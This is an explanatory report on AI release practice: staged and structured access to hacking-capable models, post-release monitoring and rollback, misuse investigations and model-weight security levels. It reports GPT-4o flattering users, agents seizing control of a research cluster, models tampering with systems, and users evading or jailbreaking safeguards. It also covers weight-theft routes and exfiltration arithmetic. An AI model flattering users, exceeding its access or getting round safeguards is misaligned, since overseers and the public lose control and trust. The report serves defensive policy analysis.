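The main argument for releasing a model in stages is that some failures appear only when many people use it. A failure could be rare enough that a test with 10,000 conversations would probably miss it, but common enough that it would almost certainly occur in a release that produces a million. It is better to find such failures with a thousand users than with a hundred million.

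A company can learn from a failure only if someone notices it. Suppose a model fails about once in 100,000 conversations, and a thousand early users each have ten conversations a day. In 13 days they would have 130,000 conversations, with a 73% chance of at least one failure. If the company notices only one failure in ten, its chance of learning about the problem in that time falls to 12%. Even after a million conversations and about ten failures, it would have a 37% chance of having noticed none of them.

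The company must also be able to stop a release. If Tern then opens to the public and has 10 million conversations a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Taking five days to fix the problem or withdraw the model would allow about 500 more failures. Much of a stage's value therefore depends on monitoring and a workable plan for withdrawal.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Fifty hospitals using Tern to check their own networks are unlikely to include anyone who lies to it to attack someone else's network. If the failure happens only when someone does that, the failure rate among the hospitals is zero, so a longer trial with the same users wouldn't reveal it.

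### Limited releases in 2026

In 2026, developers have placed the strictest limits on access to models that are good at hacking. Hacking skill helps attackers break into systems, but it also helps defenders find and fix flaws, so developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for example, offers early access to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services.

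Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set a precedent for restricted release on April 7. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release the model generally. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Partners were to use it for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

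Other limited releases were much shorter. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners on June 26 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). A post on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave July 9 as the date for wider access. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon first to a group of cyber defenders on October 28. On November 10, it announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

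| Model | First outside users | Wider access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Just over 50 organisations, April 7 | Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, June 9 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners, June 26 | Scheduled for July 9 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders, October 28 | Paying users, November 10 | 13 days |

Thirteen days is long enough to find common faults, but not to repair much of the world's software.

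### Why access widened

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access to Mythos Preview. The company argued that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need similar tools, and it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

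These reasons concern the benefits of access and the behaviour of competitors. They do not show that misuse was rarer than Anthropic had feared, and the project was poorly suited to showing this because vetted partners have little reason to attack anyone. The partners worked on repairs. They had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking and fixing flaws had become a bigger bottleneck than finding them.

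For a public release, Anthropic also needed filters that would stop criminals. It had planned to test new filters on a weaker Claude Opus model first. This is a sensible way to stage a release because a failure on a weaker model would do less damage. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough.

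Anthropic had some evidence for this. Outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The filters may have been nearly finished on June 2. But readers of the two announcements can't tell what changed in that week, or what result would have delayed the launch.

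On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline for everyone. Security expert Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in his industry believed the government's action had a factual basis (quoted in O'Brien, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations, according to The News International (*US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026).

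Anthropic could comply with the order within days because it controlled the servers that held Fable 5's weights. If the public had been able to download the weights, the order would have had no effect on copies already downloaded.

### Who chooses the users?

Developers have gradually replaced invitations with applications. The Decoder describes three levels of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5: the public model, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is for authorised attacks on a client's systems. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these terms:

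| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense** | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| **Red Team** | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | 75 | Two weeks |
| **Specialized** | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work. Organisations must also meet security requirements, including background checks for the upper two tiers. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. Some approved firms can sell products built on the models, but their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

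Published criteria are better than private selection because a rejected applicant can see what was missing and apply again after seven days. Not every developer publishes them. Google published no selection criteria when it limited its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

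Even with clear rules, a few companies decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry. Two of the Glasswing launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a smaller rival without access would be at a disadvantage. Most organisations in the June expansion maintained software whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising them is a reasonable way to prevent the most harm, but it leaves a small hospital dependent on its suppliers to find and fix flaws in its systems.

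Governments can also influence who gets access. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and told the government who the partners were, but objected to this becoming the "long-term default". Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government. Foreign organisations have particular reason to worry about losing access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access to Mythos in the June 2 expansion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA had lost access by June 19, while the American firms Dragos and Cisco still had the preview version.

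*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. This could bring in a wider range of users, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Project Glasswing. A board would still need the power to say no to a developer, and someone would have to choose its members.

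### When anyone can download the weights

Both practices are hardest to apply to open-weight models. Structured access ends once people have the weights, and staged release is possible only until then. For example, a developer can first offer the model through its own service, study how people use it, and then publish the weights.

Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on October 23, 2026, and published the weights 12 days later. Since it could not rely on filters once the weights were public, it tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

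The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). One likely reason is that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic explains the abilities of Mythos Preview this way. A developer can't remove that general skill without making the model worse at ordinary work. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model on hacking material again.

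Data filtering is still worth doing because it leaves no separate filter for a user to switch off. It may work better for specialised knowledge, such as laboratory methods for dangerous viruses, than for skills closely tied to everyday programming. But an 81% score is poor evidence that a model is safe to give to everyone permanently. Moonshot would also need to argue, for example, that attackers could already get equally good help elsewhere or that defenders have had time to prepare.

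### The case for openness

There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and publish their findings without the developer's permission. They can also adapt the model to needs the developer neglected. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of languages with few written texts, which can benefit when researchers build on openly available models.

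Openness also limits the power of the leading companies. Customers who can run a good model themselves have an alternative if a supplier raises its prices, changes its rules or cuts them off. ENISA, for example, would not have lost access to a model that it ran on its own servers. The benefit is uneven, though. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, far too large for an ordinary computer, so most people would have to rent access.

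None of these benefits requires a developer to publish a dangerous new capability as soon as it exists. Waiting delays researchers' work by some months, but the company can still publish later, whereas it can't undo publishing too early. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a model can do serious harm that no available model can, and weaker once similar models are public. In the meantime, the developer could give researchers and auditors deeper access, which would preserve some of the scrutiny.

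Delaying a release also has a limited effect when competitors don't delay theirs. In Raschka's comparison of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed a Claude model by only 93 days. If the gap in hacking ability is similar, defenders have about three months after a new capability first appears before anyone can download a model that has it. A hospital that takes six months to install a security fix would still be vulnerable at that point.

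## Monitoring and correction after release

A risk assessment can go out of date within days of a release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to handling AI incidents, separates dangers that testers missed from dangers that arose after testing. New dangers can come from changes in the model, the software around it or what people want from it.

The way people use a model can change after release. By spring 2025, more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). New tools can also change what people do with a model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can then run without a break, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country, although the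 model itself has not changed. Developers also keep training their models after release. OpenAI gave GPT-4o five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

New jailbreaks can overturn an assessment faster than anything else. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that US government agencies tested Claude Fable 5 and approved it days before its release on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the agencies' parent department restricted it after the government learned of a new way around the model's safeguards.

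### Four practices and their triggers

| Practice | What the company does | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | Gathers and checks evidence of how the model behaves and how people use it | The release, after which it continues until withdrawal |
| **Vulnerability reporting** | Gives outsiders a way to report flaws, and checks what they send | An outsider finds a flaw |
| **Incident response** | Limits the harm, fixes the cause and restores service | A confirmed problem above a level of severity set in advance |
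| **Reassessment** | Repeats the risk assessment | Further training, new tools or evidence that contradicts the old assessment |

The UK government compared vulnerability reporting for AI with software companies' bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic started a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks on HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform, and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

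Monitoring relies mostly on classifiers that check individual requests and answers. Anthropic also uses tools that summarise large numbers of conversations to find patterns, because a request can look harmless on its own. For example, one user in Russia asked Claude for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents. Each request was routine, but together they were part of an effort to get around European trade controls.

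False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. In a hypothetical example, a million people each have ten conversations a day with the model Tern, and 100 of those 10 million conversations help a criminal. A monitor that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 10,090 alerts a day, only 90 of them real. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see so many false alarms may stop treating alerts as emergencies.

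The company could investigate only accounts with two or more alerts in a day. If false alarms were independent, this would cut the number of innocent accounts flagged for investigation from nearly 10,000 a day to about 45. But a hospital's own security tester would set off the monitor repeatedly, and a criminal might get what he wanted in his first conversation.

### From banning one user to withdrawing the model

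O'Brien and colleagues divide corrections into five classes, which a company can combine. The table's last column draws mostly on their advice about preparation.

| Correction | Example for Tern | What the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on users** | Ban a criminal's accounts, or cut off everyone except approved hospitals | A way to identify users, and a list of those who keep access |
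| **Limits on frequency** | Cap the number of prompts an hour | Exemptions for customers such as emergency services |
| **Limits on abilities or features** | Filter out attack code, or stop customers from training their own versions | Filters that engineers can change quickly, and tests for side effects |
| **Limits on uses** | Stop Tern from browsing the web, or forbid its use in power grids | Checks on who the customers are and what they do with Tern |
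| **Shutdown** | Withdraw Tern, or delete it | Someone with the authority to order it, a fallback, and contracts that allow it |

Developers can easily neglect to decide who may shut down a model until an emergency occurs. In another of the guide's scenarios, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. Once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team suspects a hack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader shuts the model down without an executive's approval, as the company's plan allows. Without that permission, the model would have stayed online until somebody reached an executive.

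Some failures happen too fast for even a well-prepared team to respond. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest automating corrections where the trigger is clear and delay is dangerous, while leaving people free to act when no trigger fires.

A developer that has promised in its contracts to restore service within hours could feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model, so the guide recommends including exceptions for emergencies in those contracts. It also recommends that critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

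### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

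OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured this flattery, known as sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

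The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both had good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had liked it. This was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because people tend to like flattery. A larger or longer trial that measured approval would probably have been just as misleading.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not made compliance a condition of release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the goals the company wanted. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the measurements look good, and to announce even minor updates.

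The correction was quick because OpenAI controlled the servers and still had the old version. It was also commercially easy, since customers lost little by going back to a model they had used a week earlier.

### A surveillance platform built with Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform aimed at people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and had it infer the posters' locations, demographic groups and political leanings. Claude also wrote posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. The user was preparing more than 255 fake accounts.

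Anthropic attributed the work to the surveillance vendor S2T or someone acting for it. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a leaked S2T brochure that covered later steps, such as infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into phones. Anthropic found the platform at the pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had yet used those later steps on real targets. It banned the account and passed technical details to groups that track surveillance companies.

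This was a success, though Anthropic is the main source for it, and the ban could not stop S2T from switching to another company's model. Other cases in the same report went worse. A group in Yemen hid its purpose and split its work across many sessions to get help with guided weapons. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the group test-fired a rocket before Anthropic banned its accounts. The test appears to have failed, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude. A user in China got Claude to name ten private citizens for the police to "control", after it had first refused.

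A ban can't undo help a user has already received, so its value depends on how early the developer notices the misuse. Anthropic's report gives the month of the S2T ban but not how long the account had been active, which makes it difficult to judge how quickly the monitoring caught it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 shows how a limit on some users can turn into a shutdown. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after a suspension of 19 days by McCann's count (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

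Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many customers had built anything on either. By contrast, Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries.

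Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall, and that recalling models for such jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it also had evidence. Amazon researchers had used the jailbreak to find several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Every weaker model Anthropic tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger.

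Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
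- how easily others could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. A common scale would also make it harder for a company about to lose revenue to decide that a serious flaw is minor.

Developers are tempted to keep a risky model online because withdrawing it may lose them customers to competitors that keep theirs available. Neither of the two withdrawals shows whether a developer would resist that temptation, since OpenAI had a popular older version to go back to and Anthropic acted under a government order. A harder test would be a profitable model that had no good substitute and posed a danger only its developer knew about.

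Customers also need to know when a developer has limited a model. Fable 5's system card said that the model would give less effective help with some work on building frontier models, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible, according to a Wired report cited by Willison (2026).

### Privacy and shared records

Better monitoring usually means reading or keeping more of what customers write. Anthropic concedes that keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days has real drawbacks with customers, but even 30 days may be too short to catch an attacker who spreads an operation over months. Keeping everything for a year would help, but it would expose far more innocent people if someone stole the records.

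Investigations also cover people's ordinary work. When Anthropic investigated a Russian team developing attack drones, it linked nine accounts to the team, which had used eight of them only for normal freelance jobs. Automated summaries can reduce how much staff read, but someone still has to examine the conversations before accusing a customer of building weapons.

Even a developer that kept every record would see only part of many malicious operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind them may use different companies' models at different stages. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a network of scammers in Cambodia that may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI banned the network's accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

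OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular reports on misuse. OpenAI began in February 2024 and had reported disrupting more than 40 networks by October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Its 2026 publications include the February report, the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) and the July account of the Cambodian network. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google has also published threat reports, which OpenAI welcomed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of their own failures, including the GPT-4o update and the incidents during internal testing.

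These reports can't replace a shared record. Each company chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Anthropic also labels groups with its own codes, so a reader may not know whether another company's report describes the same group. Nobody can use such reports to work out how often misuse happens or which developer is best at stopping it.

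O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers share warnings about attacks with one another through a membership organisation, as banks do. They also point to aviation, where state bodies investigate accidents. Sharing warnings would help developers more quickly stop a group that had already attacked another developer, but only independent investigations would show the public what a developer had missed.

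## Security of weights and systems

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy that the developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw. This is the basis for the argument that security is a condition of every other safety practice. The argument has four premises:

1. Safeguards stop working once a thief has the weights.
2. The thief can afford to run the model.
3. Capable attackers want the weights and can get them.
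4. The thief could not soon get an equally good model legally.

Most safeguards fail once a model's weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks and can undo its refusal training. Filtering the training data holds up somewhat better. A risk assessment also keeps some value, since the company and the authorities can use it to judge what the thief can now do. Practices that control users therefore depend on security, though not every practice depends on it entirely.

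Running a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Running the largest models takes more chips than a lone criminal is likely to own, but a state or a rich criminal group could do it.

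States have both the means and a motive. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone, and $10 million would be a low price for a model that cost hundreds of millions to build. The motive for spending $1 billion, the top of RAND's scale, is less obvious because a state could train its own model for that much, but it may lack the chips or the know-how. RAND adds that a state can reuse its existing tools and access, so one more operation costs it much less than the full amount.

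### How much does a thief gain?

Open-weight models are the biggest problem for the argument for securing model weights. In Raschka's comparison, the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months, so someone who steals a model on its release day may have only that long before anyone can download something similar.

A thief gains more by stealing a model before its release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a theft on the first day would have given the thief a lead of about four and a half months. That is long enough to do damage, because Mythos Preview found serious flaws faster than software makers could fix them. An intruder who stayed in the network and copied each new model would keep the lead until someone noticed.

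A stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the open model that later matches its general ability. The stolen copy could be a helpful-only version, for example, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Strong security is most justified for a company's newest and unreleased models. The justification weakens as open models catch up, and disappears once the developer publishes a model's weights.

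### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, with methods ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another, because a thief may need only one that works.

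RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. To reach a level, a company must also meet all the levels below it. RAND's overview tables list 164 measures.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | New measures | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 26 | Commercial security products, multifactor login |
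| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 40 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | 40 | Tight limits on access, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 41 | Protections built into hardware, limits on outgoing data |
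| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 17 | Complete network isolation, protection equivalent to Top Secret |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practices. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker already has inside access, perhaps as an employee or through an employee's password. At SL4, it can't rely on software alone for its most important protections. At SL5, it keeps the weights disconnected from outside networks except when the model is serving users, and would rather let the service fail than make another exception.

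RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer and the layers fail independently, the attacker gets through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. An administrator who could switch off all eight layers would undo most of that benefit.

Even a company at SL4 would not stop every standard operation by a state. If it stopped 95% of them and faced ten in a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%.

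The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Public evidence can't easily settle the disagreement, because most such operations never become known.

### What has changed since 2024

The techniques and know-how that make models better are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They are harder to protect than terabytes of weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. The extended framework lists 44 attack routes, six of them new. Its main remedy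 is to divide research into compartments so that no single insider knows everything.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs and government specialists, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's first draft requirements. Weights would stay in "enclaves", isolated systems within a network that is cut off from the internet. Each enclave would be in a single building, run only approved code and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave.

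The draft also covers sabotage, whereas RAND's levels cover only theft and copying. This addition is useful because someone who secretly alters a model can invalidate its safety tests without stealing anything.

AI may have made RAND's classes out of date. Anthropic has found lone operators running hacking campaigns that once required a state (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten experts, a $10,000 operation may be as dangerous as a $1 million one used to be. Yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the 2024 definitions unchanged. Defenders can use AI too, but a company that took every measure on the 2024 list for SL3 can't assume those measures still stop the same criminals.

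### Why ordinary certificates are not enough

Business customers often ask their suppliers for ISO 27001 certification or a SOC 2 report. A company certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, has shown an auditor that it has a system for finding and treating its security risks. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against general criteria such as security and confidentiality.

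Both are useful evidence of basic discipline. But they let the company largely choose what the audit covers and which controls it uses, and neither specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop. A company could in principle pass both even if hundreds of its researchers could copy the weights.

RAND's higher security levels include stricter government standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, which US agencies apply to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, which covers cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data. Even these standards were not written for model weights, which need some unusual protections.

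**Limits on copying.** Most researchers can do their work without reading a model's weights. At SL3, they use software that lets them run or train the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A well-designed interface makes this disagreement less important, because it lets hundreds of people work with the model while keeping the number who can copy it very small.

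**Control of outgoing data.** A model's weights are much larger than the answers it gives. Suppose the weights of a hypothetical model, Tern, take up 3 terabytes, and Tern sends out 10 million answers a day of 5,000 bytes each, or 50 gigabytes. If the hardware can't send more than that per day, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 60 days to get the weights out, and one who used only 1% of the traffic to avoid notice would need more than 16 years.

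With a hundred times as much traffic, those times fall to about 14 hours and 60 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The calculation suggests that a limit can be very effective for an unreleased model with a few hundred users, but much less effective for a popular public service.

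**Protected hardware.** Encryption normally protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip must decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware, where even the machine's administrator can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. For example, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not design against physical attacks.

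RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but SL2 does not cover them. The draft SL5 standard has five levels of vetting, from basic background checks to interviews with an employee's references. It also requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models.

These measures would not stop distillation, which copies a model's abilities through its public interface, so even a company with perfectly secure weights would need to monitor its customers. The only misuse case in Anthropic's September report that involved its Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation.

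### AI agents as insiders

Companies also give AI agents access to code and servers, so an agent can do much of what a malicious employee can. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters. An agent can also leak secrets by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access could show researchers material from projects they are not allowed to see.

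SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent security incidents involving its models.

The SL5 draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider and predicts that defences against states will overlap substantially with defences against AI. Some controls do work against both. A limit on outgoing data slows a model as much as a spy, and an enclave that runs only approved code is hard for either to exploit. But background checks are no use against a model, and a rule that two parties must approve an action is weak if both are copies of the same model, because they may share a flaw. The draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models.

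### What companies say they meet

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aims as making the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and protecting its weights from theft. The company had narrowed the range of attackers the security standard covers on May 14. According to Anthropic's change log, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

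Despite the similar name, ASL-3 was therefore not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders, including RAND's example of a senior member of a research team. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the exception, and no company could honestly promise to stop every spy on its staff. But Anthropic made the change in the same month that the standard first applied to a released model, so it looks as if the company fitted the standard to what it could already do.

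Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels. Version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that reach its weapons or cyberattack thresholds, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development for models at its High threshold. Neither policy shows what level of security the company has reached.

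On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, which would be enough to stop most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker similarly estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3.

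The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the rating alone does not show which protections are missing. "Just below SL3" could mean that a company lacks a few minor controls or that it has no good defence against insiders. The rating is still worrying because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, which makes it an attractive target for the attackers that SL3 does not cover.

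### Known leaks

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model's weights leaked irreversibly. The leaks involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The leaks are therefore compatible with Bengio and colleagues' finding of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

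The lack of known thefts is only slightly reassuring. Hackers have reached source code at Google and Microsoft, which both spend heavily on security. A spy who copied a model would also have good reason to hide the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

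Companies also rely on encryption to protect their weights, and some of it has turned out to be weaker than experts thought. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public.

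The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to these standards in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They are also withholding their methods and have tightened security around their most capable models.

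The new deadline matters for weight security because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. RAND's 2026 framework includes post-quantum encryption only from its fourth level, so on this measure the two companies plan to go beyond the level the reviews reportedly gave them. However, better encryption won't stop a bribed employee or an intruder with an administrator's password.

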